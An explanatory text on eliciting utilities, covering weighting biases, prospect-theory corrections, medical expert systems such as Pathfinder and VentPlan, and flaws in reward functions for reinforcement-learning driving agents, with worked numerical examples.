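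The wording of an outcome affects what people think of it, and how the attributes are laid out affects their weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the same objectives at different levels of detail. They found that an objective gets more total weight when the analyst divides it into parts.

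One proposed explanation is that people begin by sharing the weight equally and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* turns this idea into a model for estimating and correcting the error. In a simplified version, the patient above moves only halfway from equal shares to her true weights of 0.5 for pain, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for delay. With three attributes, her stated weight on cost is halfway between 0.33 and 0.3, or about 0.32, and treatment B still wins narrowly, by 0.613 to 0.604. If the analyst lists the treatment fee and lost wages separately, there are four attributes with equal shares of 0.25, so the two parts of cost start with 0.5 between them. Their combined weight ends up at 0.40, and treatment A wins by 0.619 to 0.569, even though the patient and the treatments are the same.

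Some researchers dispute that splitting attributes has a uniform effect. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) reanalyzed earlier data and argued that average weights across a large group do not describe any individual, partly because averages drift toward equal weights. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports a later experiment in which splitting raised some weights and lowered others. Its explanation is that people's answers mainly reflect the order in which they rank the attributes, and only partly how strongly they feel about each. The experiment still confirms that the layout of the tree affects the weights, but an analyst cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the weight of every split attribute.

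A related error is to keep the same weight when an attribute's range changes. A swing weight measures the value of going from the worst level to the best, so the weight should fall in proportion when the analyst narrows the range. Suppose the patient's options now cost between €500 and €1,500, with the ranges for pain and delay unchanged. The cost swing is half as large as before and deserves 30 points instead of 60. With 30 points, treatment B still beats treatment A, by 0.647 to 0.588. If the patient keeps 60, A wins by 0.65 to 0.55, because each euro now counts twice as much in the function as it does to her. A wins whenever she gives cost more than 40 points, so she could make more than half of the correction and still get the wrong recommendation.

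In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted their weights when an attribute's range changed, but by less than the theory requires. The error was smaller when the researchers estimated weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly. Weights were no better when people relied on whatever range they had in mind, as they do when answering the importance questions of the analytic hierarchy process.

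### Whether there is a value to find

The decision psychologist Baruch Fischhoff put the underlying question in the title of a 1991 essay, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* People may have a utility for each outcome and report it with some error. Or they may have no such number for unfamiliar outcomes and construct an answer when asked, in which case the analyst's choice of question helps create the preference.

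The errors described above fit the second view fairly well. Farquhar reports that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein argued that analysts may unavoidably shape people's answers by framing the problem, choosing the scales and deciding how people respond, and may even change their values. The same three psychologists had reviewed the evidence on anchoring, in which people start from a convenient number and adjust too little, in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1976). In *Bias in Utility Assessments*, giving people an explicit anchor could change both the size and the direction of the error, which makes it harder to correct an answer by subtracting a known bias.

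Decision analysts usually see disagreement among a person's answers as a reason to continue the discussion. The last of the five steps that Farquhar takes from Keeney and Raiffa is a consistency check, and the analyst may return to earlier steps when answers conflict. People often revise their answers once they learn what those answers imply. Farquhar also recommends using more than one method, since a person can answer a single type of question consistently just by applying a rule of thumb.

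Some values appear to be steady. In *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, people assessed air-pollution policies by their cost to consumers and the illness and deaths that would remain, and their direct judgments were quite stable over two weeks. But a person can answer the same question the same way twice and still answer an equivalent question differently, as the Murcia students did, so stability over time does not show which answer to use.

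If a utility function predicts a person's real choices well, that is weak evidence that its weights are the person's own. According to *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, a weighted sum of the right attributes predicts choices well even when the weights are wrong and the person is thinking in an entirely different way.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, of expected utility, proposed correcting the answers with a formula. They relied on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. It holds that people overweight small probabilities, underweight larger ones, and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In a standard gamble, the person presumably takes the sure outcome as a starting point, so death counts as a loss and weighs about 2.25 times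 as much as a gain of the same size. The corrected utility is

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + 2.25 w⁻(1 − p)],

where w⁺ and w⁻ convert stated probabilities of gains and losses into the weights that people give them. For the median answer of 0.68 in Murcia, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates make w⁺(0.68) about 0.52 and w⁻(0.32) about 0.34. The corrected utility is 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.77), or 0.40.

In the 2001 experiment, these corrections removed the discrepancies between probability and certainty equivalence. The later study, which compared five methods, was a harder test. Applied to the median answers in the table, the corrections change the utilities to 0.40, 0.46, 0.47, 0.70 and 0.46. The fourth method, which had given one of the lowest utilities, is now far above the other four. Bleichrodt and colleagues made 60 comparisons between methods across both health states and three durations. Of these,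 44 showed significant differences under expected utility, 33 with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, and 15 with parameters fitted to the students themselves. The fitted parameters were chosen to make the methods agree, so part of the improvement was guaranteed.

Other experimenters doubt that prospect theory describes the error correctly. *Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2011) found that expected utility works well when both options are uncertain but fails near certainty for about 40% of people. It strongly rejected prospect theory's weighting of probabilities and favored a simpler explanation, a direct preference for certainty. The evidence is more favorable for loss aversion, the other half of the correction. Some papers have claimed that loss aversion disappears at small stakes, but *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2023)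 argues that those papers used a definition that mixes it with other effects.

If certainty is the main problem, an analyst can avoid it by asking only about pairs of gambles. For state A, this gives a utility of 0.46 to 0.49 without correction. Some researchers expect to remain uncertain about a user's utilities whatever they ask, so they have built planners that limit regret, the amount the user could lose if the true utility turned out to be different.

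Correcting an answer also means overruling the person who gave it. In the first Murcia question, the median student was indifferent between 24 years in state A and a 68% chance of 24 healthy years, so that student would refuse the operation with a 65% chance of success. The corrected utility of 0.40 implies that the student should have it. The 2001 proposal treats the refusal as a bias, although a patient who refuses may care a great deal about not dying on the operating table. Bursztajn, a psychiatrist, similarly objected in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (1982) that the methods may not follow rules that a patient wishes to live by.

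Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend their formula only when the analyst cannot go over the answers with the person. A doctor can explain that one calculation favors the operation but the patient's own answer goes against it, and let the patient decide. But a planner that stores 0.40 as the utility of state A will recommend the operation.

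## Medical expert systems and whose utilities they use

An expert system is a program that gives advice using knowledge its builders collected from specialists. If it recommends tests or treatments by expected utility, it also needs somebody's preferences about pain, risk, cost and survival. The patient bears most of the consequences, but the builders don't know who the patient will be when they write the program, so the builders of several early systems took the utilities from a doctor.

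### The acute renal failure program

In acute renal failure the kidneys suddenly stop working. Some tests that would identify the cause can make the patient worse, so a doctor has to weigh what a test would reveal against that risk. Betaque and Gorry (1971), in *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem*, built a program that used expected utility to make this trade-off. Anthony Gorry, a computer scientist at MIT, and three physicians described the approach to doctors in 1973.

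*Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project* (Gorry, 1972) describes the program, which covered fifteen diseases. A kidney specialist supplied the probabilities linking diseases to findings. The utilities also came from a specialist, who answered standard gambles on the patient's behalf. The utility of a test accounted for its pain, cost, staff time and risk.

At each stage the program found the best treatment given the current probabilities. For each available test, it then worked out how every possible result would change the probabilities and the best treatment, averaged over the results, and counted the cost of the test. When no test was worth its cost, it recommended a treatment.

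The program made the same decisions as expert kidney specialists in over 90% of the test cases. The researchers also built versions from two experts' judgments, and each version agreed more closely with its own expert than the other expert did. This suggests that the elicitation captured something specific to each doctor. But the two experts supplied both probabilities and utilities, so the comparison does not show how much of their disagreement was about values.

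Gorry thought that the tests were strongly biased in the program's favor, because the short list of diseases, their rigid definitions and the limited choice of treatments all suited a program that searches through options. He also described a failure involving a patient who had acute glomerulonephritis, an inflammation of the kidneys, along with severe high blood pressure, which is unusual in that disease. The program diagnosed the inflammation and chose the same treatment for it as the doctors, but the doctors also treated the blood pressure. The program had no way to detect that need, and changing the weights on the outcomes it did consider would not have helped.

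The probabilities also caused errors. Blood in the urine is an important sign in acute renal failure, but a patient with a catheter will usually have it whatever the disease. Gorry could fix each of these errors, but he doubted he could anticipate all the others. He concluded that decision analysis works when someone has already reduced the problem to a small, well-defined choice, and he began work on a program that used experts' rules of thumb.

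### Pathfinder's table of utilities

Pathfinder helps pathologists identify lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began the project in 1983. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes a version that covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features, such as the number and arrangement of certain cells. The pathologist enters what she has seen, and Pathfinder lists the possible diseases with their probabilities and suggests which features to examine next.

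Early versions of Pathfinder chose the next feature only by how much information it would provide, which treated every mistake as equally serious. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) explains why this was unacceptable. A patient with a viral infection who is told it is cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for several weeks, but a patient with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, who is told it is a minor infection may die. Prompt treatment gave a 90% chance of a cure, but the chance might be below 20% by the time major symptoms sent the patient back to a doctor.

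Pathfinder's developers gave it a utility u(d_j, d_k) for every pair of diseases. This is the value assigned when the patient has disease d_j and the pathologist diagnoses d_k. Each utility takes account of the patient's life expectancy, the pain of the disease and its treatment, the distress to the patient and family, and the financial cost. The program has no separate weights for these attributes, so someone reading the table of utilities can see how bad a particular mistake is but not how much of that is due to pain or to a shorter life.

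Heckerman and colleagues argued that the utilities should be the patient's, because a pathologist only provides information. But eliciting them from every patient would have been slow and expensive, so they used the pathologist Bharat Nathwani as a representative patient. He had supplied most of Pathfinder's medical knowledge and knew the consequences of many possible mistakes.

Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, list several ways an expert's preferences differ from a typical patient's. Experts like to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment and prognosis, because doing so helps research and future patients. They are also embarrassed by wrong diagnoses and worry about lawsuits. To remove these concerns, Nathwani, the expert, imagined that he had each disease himself.

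With about 60 diseases, the table has about 3,600 entries. Nathwani grouped diseases that had identical treatments and prognoses, which left 36 groups and 1,296 entries. The team then built many of the remaining utilities from parts, such as the harm of delaying the right treatment or of treating a disease the patient does not have. This removed more than 80% of the direct questions, but the utility model still took about 60 hours to build.

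### Micromorts

The utility table had to compare the harm of two weeks of antibiotics with that of a fatal error. Standard gambles work badly for minor harms because the answers are very close to 1. Asking people to price risks also fails if the analyst assumes that the price rises in proportion to the risk. That assumption implies that someone who would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would also accept $10 million to be killed.

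The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed a model in 1980 that avoids this. In his model, the price a person would require to accept a small risk of death, typically below 1 in 1,000, is proportional to the risk. For larger risks the price rises much faster, and beyond some probability of death no amount of money is enough. Howard also defined the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death.

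Asked what he would pay to avoid various chances of death, Nathwani gave answers with a median of $20 million for a whole life, or $20 per micromort. The team could then put minor harms on the same scale as deadly ones. If he would pay $100 to avoid taking antibiotics for two weeks, that was worth 5 micromorts, and the utility of the outcome was

1 − 0.000005 = 0.999995.

For major harms, the team asked him to consider a gamble. For example, he imagined that he had Hodgkin's disease and that his doctors had mistaken it for mononucleosis, a viral infection. A magic pill would cure him with probability 1 − p and kill him immediately and painlessly with probability p. The team found the value of p at which he was indifferent between taking the pill and staying as he was, and set the utility of the misdiagnosis to 1 − p.

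The six decimal places make the exchange rate look more reliable than it is. The pricing questions used risks from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000, mostly above the range where price is proportional to risk in Howard's model. Nathwani's answers fitted a constant price only to within a factor of 2. David Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013), which first appeared in 1988, reported the same expert's value as $10 per micromort, and the later papers do not explain why it doubled.

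At $10 per micromort, avoiding the antibiotics is worth 10 micromorts instead of 5, so every harm Nathwani priced in dollars counts twice as much relative to the harms he assessed with the pill. Suppose a patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of syphilis, and the only drawback of treatment is $100 worth of inconvenience. At $20 per micromort, treatment is worthwhile if untreated syphilis is worse than a 0.5% chance of immediate death, but at $10 it must be worse than a 1% chance.

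Nathwani's preferences also changed while he was stating them. For the 1988 study, he first ranked the diseases by how bad it would be to have each one and be correctly diagnosed, and then gave each a number. He revised the ranking considerably as he went, and about halfway through he exclaimed, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" These changes are consistent with Fischhoff's suggestion that people construct some of their preferences when an analyst asks for them.

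### Choosing a diagnosis

With the table complete, a program can choose a diagnosis by expected utility. If φ stands for everything the pathologist has observed, the expected utility of diagnosing d_k is

eu(d_k | φ) = Σ p(d_j | φ) × u(d_j, d_k), summed over all diseases d_j,

and the program picks the diagnosis for which this is highest. It may differ from the most probable disease.

Heckerman and colleagues describe a patient who has mononucleosis with probability 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease with probability 0.1. Immediate treatment for Hodgkin's disease improves the chance of survival if the patient has it, but it involves chemotherapy and radiation, is likely to make the patient sterile and raises the risk of other cancers. The utilities below are invented for two patients, the second of whom minds the treatment more.

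| Patient has | Diagnosis | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mononucleosis | Mononucleosis | 1 | 1 |
| Mononucleosis | Hodgkin's disease | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hodgkin's disease | Hodgkin's disease | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hodgkin's disease | Mononucleosis | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For both patients, a diagnosis of mononucleosis has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.92. A diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease has an expected utility of 0.935 for the first patient and 0.885 for the second. The program would therefore diagnose Hodgkin's disease in the first patient and mononucleosis in the second, although their tissue and probabilities are the same.

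Heckerman and colleagues found this kind of sensitivity in Pathfinder. Replacing utilities suited to one patient with utilities suited to another could significantly change the recommended diagnosis. They therefore had Pathfinder report probabilities without recommending a diagnosis, and left the decision to the physicians and the patient. The researchers hoped that pathologists would get used to stating their uncertainty as probabilities and that patients would eventually take part in the decision through a shared model.

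They do not say how often the diagnosis changed, and Heckerman's 1988 study suggests that it may not have been often. Across 24 cases, choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility instead of the most probable disease reduced the average loss by only 20 micromorts, from 831 to 811. In 20 of the cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and prognosis, so the utilities could make little difference.

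These findings are compatible because a resident pathologist had entered every notable feature she saw in those 24 cases, which usually left one disease, or one group of equivalent diseases, much more probable than the rest. Utilities matter more when substantial uncertainty remains, as with the patient who has a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease. In most of Heckerman's cases, someone could have predicted the program's choice from the probabilities alone. In the difficult cases, they would also need the utility table and would need to know whose utilities it contained.

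### Choosing the next test

Pathfinder does recommend which feature to examine next, and it uses Nathwani's utilities to do so. The ideal method would compare every possible sequence of observations, but the number of sequences grows too fast. Pathfinder therefore looks one step ahead, assuming that the pathologist will examine one more feature and then make a diagnosis. The value of information is the expected gain from seeing that feature before choosing:

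vi(f | φ) = Σ p(i | φ) × [eu(best diagnosis after seeing i) − eu(current diagnosis, given i)],

summed over the possible results i of examining feature f. Both expected utilities use the probabilities that would hold after the result. Pathfinder subtracts the cost of examining the feature, after converting dollars to micromorts, and recommends the feature with the highest net value. If no feature has a positive net value, it suggests stopping.

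A feature is worth examining only if at least one of its possible results would change the diagnosis, because other results add nothing to the sum. Pathfinder looked only one step ahead, so it could stop too early when two features were useless separately but valuable together. Gorry and Octo Barnett had found in 1968 that looking one step ahead caused little loss of accuracy in a program for congenital heart disease. The Pathfinder team had not run a similar experiment, but Nathwani was almost always impressed by the questions the program asked.

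Suppose that a feature appears in 80% of patients with Hodgkin's disease and 5% of those with mononucleosis. For both invented patients, the best diagnosis is Hodgkin's disease if the pathologist finds the feature and mononucleosis if she does not. Looking for the feature is worth 0.031 to the first patient and 0.040 to the second. The program would recommend looking for it in both patients, even though it would diagnose them differently without that information.

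The Pathfinder team checked whether the details of the utility table affected the system's test recommendations. They made a second version with a crude utility of 1 if the diagnosis correctly classified the disease as benign or malignant, and 0 otherwise. The two versions often made similar recommendations, so the team allowed Pathfinder to recommend tests. They suggested that the utilities matter less here because the choice of a test also depends on how informative and expensive each feature is.

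The study was informal, and the paper reports no count of cases or rate of agreement. In the invented example, looking for the feature is worth 0.035 under the crude utility, close to its value under either patient's own utility. But if the feature appeared in 10% of mononucleosis patients instead of 5%, even a patient who had it would be slightly more likely to have mononucleosis than Hodgkin's disease. A system using the crude utility would then diagnose a benign disease whether or not the pathologist saw the feature, so looking for it would have no value. Under the two patients' own utilities, it would still be worth 0.029 and 0.035. Decision analysts have since studied such cases more systematically, along with flat maxima, where the best choice and its neighbors score almost equally well.

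Studying Pathfinder's 3,600 utilities therefore helps little in predicting its next question. It would usually be enough to know the probabilities and that the program treats confusing a malignant disease with a benign one as serious. The probabilities are much harder to read, and the latest version in 1992 contained more than 14,000 that Nathwani had assessed.

### How accurate Pathfinder was

Heckerman and Nathwani compared two versions of Pathfinder on 53 difficult cases that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani. Pathfinder 1 treated the features as independent of one another once the disease is known, which is false for lymph nodes. Pathfinder 2 used a belief network, a graph of which features depend on which others. Both versions used the same utility table.

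A community pathologist examined the slides and entered the features. Nathwani saw only her list and wrote down his own disease probabilities, which served as the gold standard. The true disease would have been an unfair standard because she missed or misread some features, and an earlier study had found that such errors hid any difference between the versions.

For each case, the researchers found the diagnosis with the highest expected utility under Pathfinder's probabilities and the one with the highest expected utility under Nathwani's. They scored both diagnoses using Nathwani's probabilities. Pathfinder's inferential loss was the difference:

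loss = eu(gold-standard diagnosis) − eu(Pathfinder's diagnosis).

The loss is 0 when the two diagnoses are the same. Nathwani also rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them.

| Measure | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nathwani's average rating | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Diagnoses matching the gold standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average inferential loss | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |
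| Approximate time to build the probabilities | 48 hours | 85 hours |

The losses are easier to interpret than a rating difference of about 1 point. At $20 per micromort, the better probabilities were worth about $6,000 per case. Heckerman and Nathwani calculated that if the builders earned a combined $400 an hour, the extra work would pay for itself after three cases. At the earlier rate of $10 per micromort, it would take about five.

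The averages depend on very few cases. Pathfinder 1 chose a different diagnosis from the gold standard in only 6 cases, and its reported mean and standard deviation imply that one of them accounted for nearly half of the total loss. The statistical test gave an 8% chance of a difference this large if the two versions were equally good. Heckerman and Nathwani also concluded that Pathfinder 2 was at least as accurate as Nathwani, but his judgments were the standard, so his loss was 0 in every case by definition. The test only failed to find a clear difference between Pathfinder 2's average loss of 16 and his 0. The study is better evidence that the program reproduced his reasoning than that either of them was right.

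Nathwani also supplied the utilities, so another patient might assign different losses to the same mistakes. Pathfinder 2's improvement of 324 micromorts came from other changes, since its utility table stayed the same. In the 1988 study, using an early, flawed method of combining evidence instead of Bayes' rule raised the average loss by almost 10,000 micromorts, equivalent to another 1 in 100 chance of death. That is about 500 times the 20 micromorts saved by using the utilities instead of choosing the most probable disease.

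### VentPlan

Pathfinder's options are a fixed list of diagnoses and features. A program that adjusts a ventilator, a machine that breathes for a patient, has many more options because it can combine the settings in many ways. *The Design and Implementation of a Ventilator-Management Advisor* (Rutledge and colleagues, 1993) describes VentPlan, which recommended settings for four of the controls.

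VentPlan used a belief network to convert the patient's diagnosis and measurements into probabilities for quantities such as how well the lungs were working. A mathematical model of the heart and lungs then predicted the effects of different ventilator settings on that patient. A multiattribute model of physicians' preferences scored the predicted results, and VentPlan searched for the settings with the highest score.

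The preference model showed what condition physicians wanted the patient to be in, but not which settings would produce it, because that depended on the model of the heart and lungs. If that model was wrong for a patient, the search could favor a setting because of the error. The preferences could also be wrong for settings that the physicians did not consider when specifying their preferences.

The team evaluated VentPlan retrospectively on ventilator changes made for postoperative patients in a surgical intensive care unit. Such a study can compare a program's advice with what clinicians did, but it cannot show what would have happened to patients if clinicians had followed the advice. Agreement with clinicians would also be weak evidence about the patients' preferences, since the program's preferences came from physicians. Designers of later planners for treating sepsis often did not elicit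 preferences and instead used organ failure scores in the reward.

### Patients' and clinicians' utilities

A program can use a doctor's utilities if patients would give similar ones, or if the differences are too small to change the advice. The study of laryngeal cancer by McNeil and colleagues shows the risk of using one set for every patient. One in five of the people they interviewed would choose radiation to keep their voices, but a program with the majority's utilities would recommend surgery to everyone.

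Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Warfarin, a drug that reduces clotting, prevents many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. In *Differences Between Perspectives of Physicians and Patients on Anticoagulation in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, Devereaux and colleagues (2001) questioned 63 physicians who treated the condition and 61 people at high risk of developing it. On average, the physicians would accept at most 10.3 additional bleeds per 100 patients over two years, and the patients 17.4. To consider warfarin worthwhile, the patients required it to prevent at least 1.8 strokes per 100 patients on average, and the physicians 2.5. If warfarin caused 14 additional bleeds per 100 patients over two years, a program using the average physician's limit would reject it, while one using the average patient's limit would accept it.

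Patients may want either more or less treatment than doctors give them. In *The Impact of Patients' Preferences on the Treatment of Atrial Fibrillation*, Protheroe and colleagues (2000) ran a separate decision analysis for each of 97 older patients, using that patient's own preferences. The analysis favored drugs such as warfarin for 59 of them, considerably fewer than the guidelines of the time would have treated. A designer could not correct for both findings by adding a fixed amount to a doctor's utility for strokes or bleeding.

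## Writing and checking rewards for agents that act over many steps

Each of Pathfinder's utilities described one finished outcome, such as a particular misdiagnosis. An agent that acts over many steps usually receives its utility in parts as it acts. A self-driving car might lose a little for every fraction of a second on the road and a lot for a collision. Its total utility depends on how often each of these happens, which the reward function doesn't specify.

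### Horizon, discount and cost per step

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Bradley Knox and colleagues wrote out ten published reward functions in full. One, for crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. If a broken-down truck blocks the way and there is no time limit, the penalties for waiting add up to 10 after 200 seconds, as much as for a collision. Without discounting, a car facing a longer wait therefore scores better by hitting the truck. With the designers' discount factor of 0.99 per step, the total penalty for waiting forever is only 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, so the car scores better by waiting.

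The published task had a 20-second limit, which also capped the penalty for waiting at 1. In other designs, however, accumulated penalties for lack of progress can exceed the collision penalty when an obstacle blocks the road, as Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) warn in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*.

A discount factor applies once per step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. At 0.99, a reward loses half its value after 69 steps. That is 2.3 seconds in a racing game where the agent acts 30 times a second, and more than two minutes for a lane-changing agent that acts every 2 seconds. Another of the ten functions uses a factor of 0.9 with steps of 0.1 seconds. Its stated penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 100, but a collision 3 seconds ahead counts for about 4, while driving at 60 km/h can earn 60 on the current step alone.

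Rewarding progress also assumes that completing a fraction of a trip is worth that fraction of a full trip. Knox and colleagues imagine a taxi that is rewarded in proportion to how much of the route it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but the researchers would much rather use the second.

### Hints that create loops

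In reinforcement learning, an agent finds its policy by trying actions and observing the rewards. If the only reward comes when the agent reaches the goal, it may act for a long time before it receives any. Designers therefore often add small rewards for behavior that seems to lead toward the goal, a practice called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded it for moving toward the goal and did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading toward the goal and lost none while heading away.

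The delivery robot can fall into the same trap. Suppose only its four-step safe route is open, and the designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A forward step now earns 2 points, a backward step costs 1, and a round trip earns 1. On the last square before the goal, the robot can deliver for 12 points, which ends the run, or step back and forth forever, which is worth

(2γ − 1) / (1 − γ²).

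This is 4.2 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 49 at 0.99. With the same reward function, the robot delivers the parcel at 0.9 but never delivers it at 0.99. Its behavior changes at a factor of about 0.96.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

The obvious repair is to take back the 3 points whenever the robot moves away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the hint for moving from s to s′ is

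F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the hints along any path add up to the potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. If the robot's squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has 12, each forward step earns 3 and each backward step loses 3. Stepping forward and back therefore uses two steps and earns nothing from the hints. Every route from the first square to the goal earns 12 from them.

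Ng and colleagues proved that hints of this form never change which policies are best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, gives a short version of the proof. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. It satisfies a form of the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′).

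Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract the average of γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max over a′ of [Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation for the problem with hints, so its action values are the original ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it cannot change which action ranks highest. If there is no discounting, the proof also requires that every run eventually ends.

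Conversely, if the added reward does not have this form, it changes the best policy for some transition probabilities and original rewards. A designer who knows the task well may still be able to show that a particular added reward is harmless in that task.

A good potential estimates how much reward remains to be earned from each state. Ng and colleagues tested a grid world where each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and earned a reward of −1, so they used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. With a perfect estimate, every state's optimal value would be zero once the hints were added, and the agent would only need to compare immediate rewards.

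Someone predicting the best policy can ignore potential-based hints if the designer has kept them separate from the rest of the reward. However, Jeon, Heim and colleagues report in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that most successful robot learning has used ordinary shaping, which is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Eight checks on published rewards

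Knox and colleagues developed eight checks that a person can apply to a reward function. They tried them on 19 publications about reinforcement learning for driving, and examined ten of these closely, usually with help from the original researchers. Some publications did not give enough information for every check. A function that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is a warning.

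| Check | Sign of trouble | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behavior that should help, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | A higher score for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more risk than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behavior in a trained agent that the reward encourages | No count |
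| 5. Missing attributes | No term for something people care about | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Adjustments to the reward until the agent performs well | 8 of 8 |
| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the full reward, discount, step length or ending conditions | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms rewarded staying near the center of the lane, overtaking and keeping the wheel straight, and penalized changing lanes. These terms usually encourage good driving, but the lane-change penalty would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten closely examined publications used shaping, and none of them separated the shaping terms from the true reward. Most of the eight also evaluated their trained agents by a measure other than the reward, such as the rate of successful trips.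 If such an agent crashes often, a reader can't tell whether the reward favored crashing or the optimizer performed poorly.

The fifth check is strict. Knox and colleagues listed eight attributes, including fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car, and a function failed if it lacked any of them. They call the exercise highly subjective. But Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications that left out comfort, which suggests that the strict checklist doesn't fully explain the omissions.

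The researchers found no blatant loopholes, perhaps because designers had already removed them by trial and error. They did find a mild one in the racing game, where the trained car never took the best line through a bend because its reward kept it in the middle of the track.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine functions. One of these, for driving through a roundabout, subtracts 10 points for a collision, presumably meant as a serious penalty, but adds 4.9 points for every tenth of a second the car drives at its best speed. A collision that pushes the car out of its lane subtracts 11 points, which is less than the car gains in a quarter of a second at that speed. Under this function, the crash scores 601.5, a completed trip 1,225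 and staying parked −50.

The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is more lopsided. According to Knox and colleagues, it adds 1 for each meter traveled, subtracts 2 for leaving the lane completely, and subtracts 0.00002 for a total loss of the car. A one-kilometer trip that ends in a crash at the halfway point scores 501, compared with 0 for not moving.

These scores depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all the publications used. But the gaps are so large that more careful assumptions would be unlikely to change many results. One of the seven functions that prefer the crash is for a racing game, where crashing hurts nobody.

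The alignment measure that Muslimani and colleagues tested on practitioners extends this check to many comparisons at once. They acknowledge that it could mislead designers if the rankings a person gives it do not reflect what that person believes.

### Indifference points and human drivers

A function can rank a parked car above a certain crash and still accept far too much risk. The third check looks for the probability of success p at which the function scores driving and staying parked equally, called the indifference point:

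G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a trip. This is the standard gamble from utility elicitation, put to the function instead of a person.

Suppose the reward is 100 for arriving, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If p is the chance of arriving rather than crashing, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 100p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 10/110, or about 9.1%. The agent prefers to drive whenever its chance of arriving is higher than that, even if it crashes on nine trips out of ten.

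Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance that people can compare with accident statistics:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

At the indifference point there are p / (1 − p) successful trips for each crash, and the crash happens halfway through a trip. With one-kilometer trips, the example function's indifference point is one collision every 0.6 km.

Only two of the nine published functions have a meaningful indifference point, the chance of success at which driving and staying parked score the same. The other seven score even a certain crash above staying parked. The intersection function's indifference point works out to one collision every 0.11 km. The function for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, is more cautious, with an indifference point of 96.2%, or one collision every 1.02 km. It subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, 0.1 for every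 change of speed, and at least 500 for a collision, with more at higher speeds. A successful 40-meter trip scores −31, a crash about −2,342, and sitting still until the 120-second limit −120. The paper gives −515.71 for the crash, but −2,342 follows from the formula and matches the paper's indifference point.

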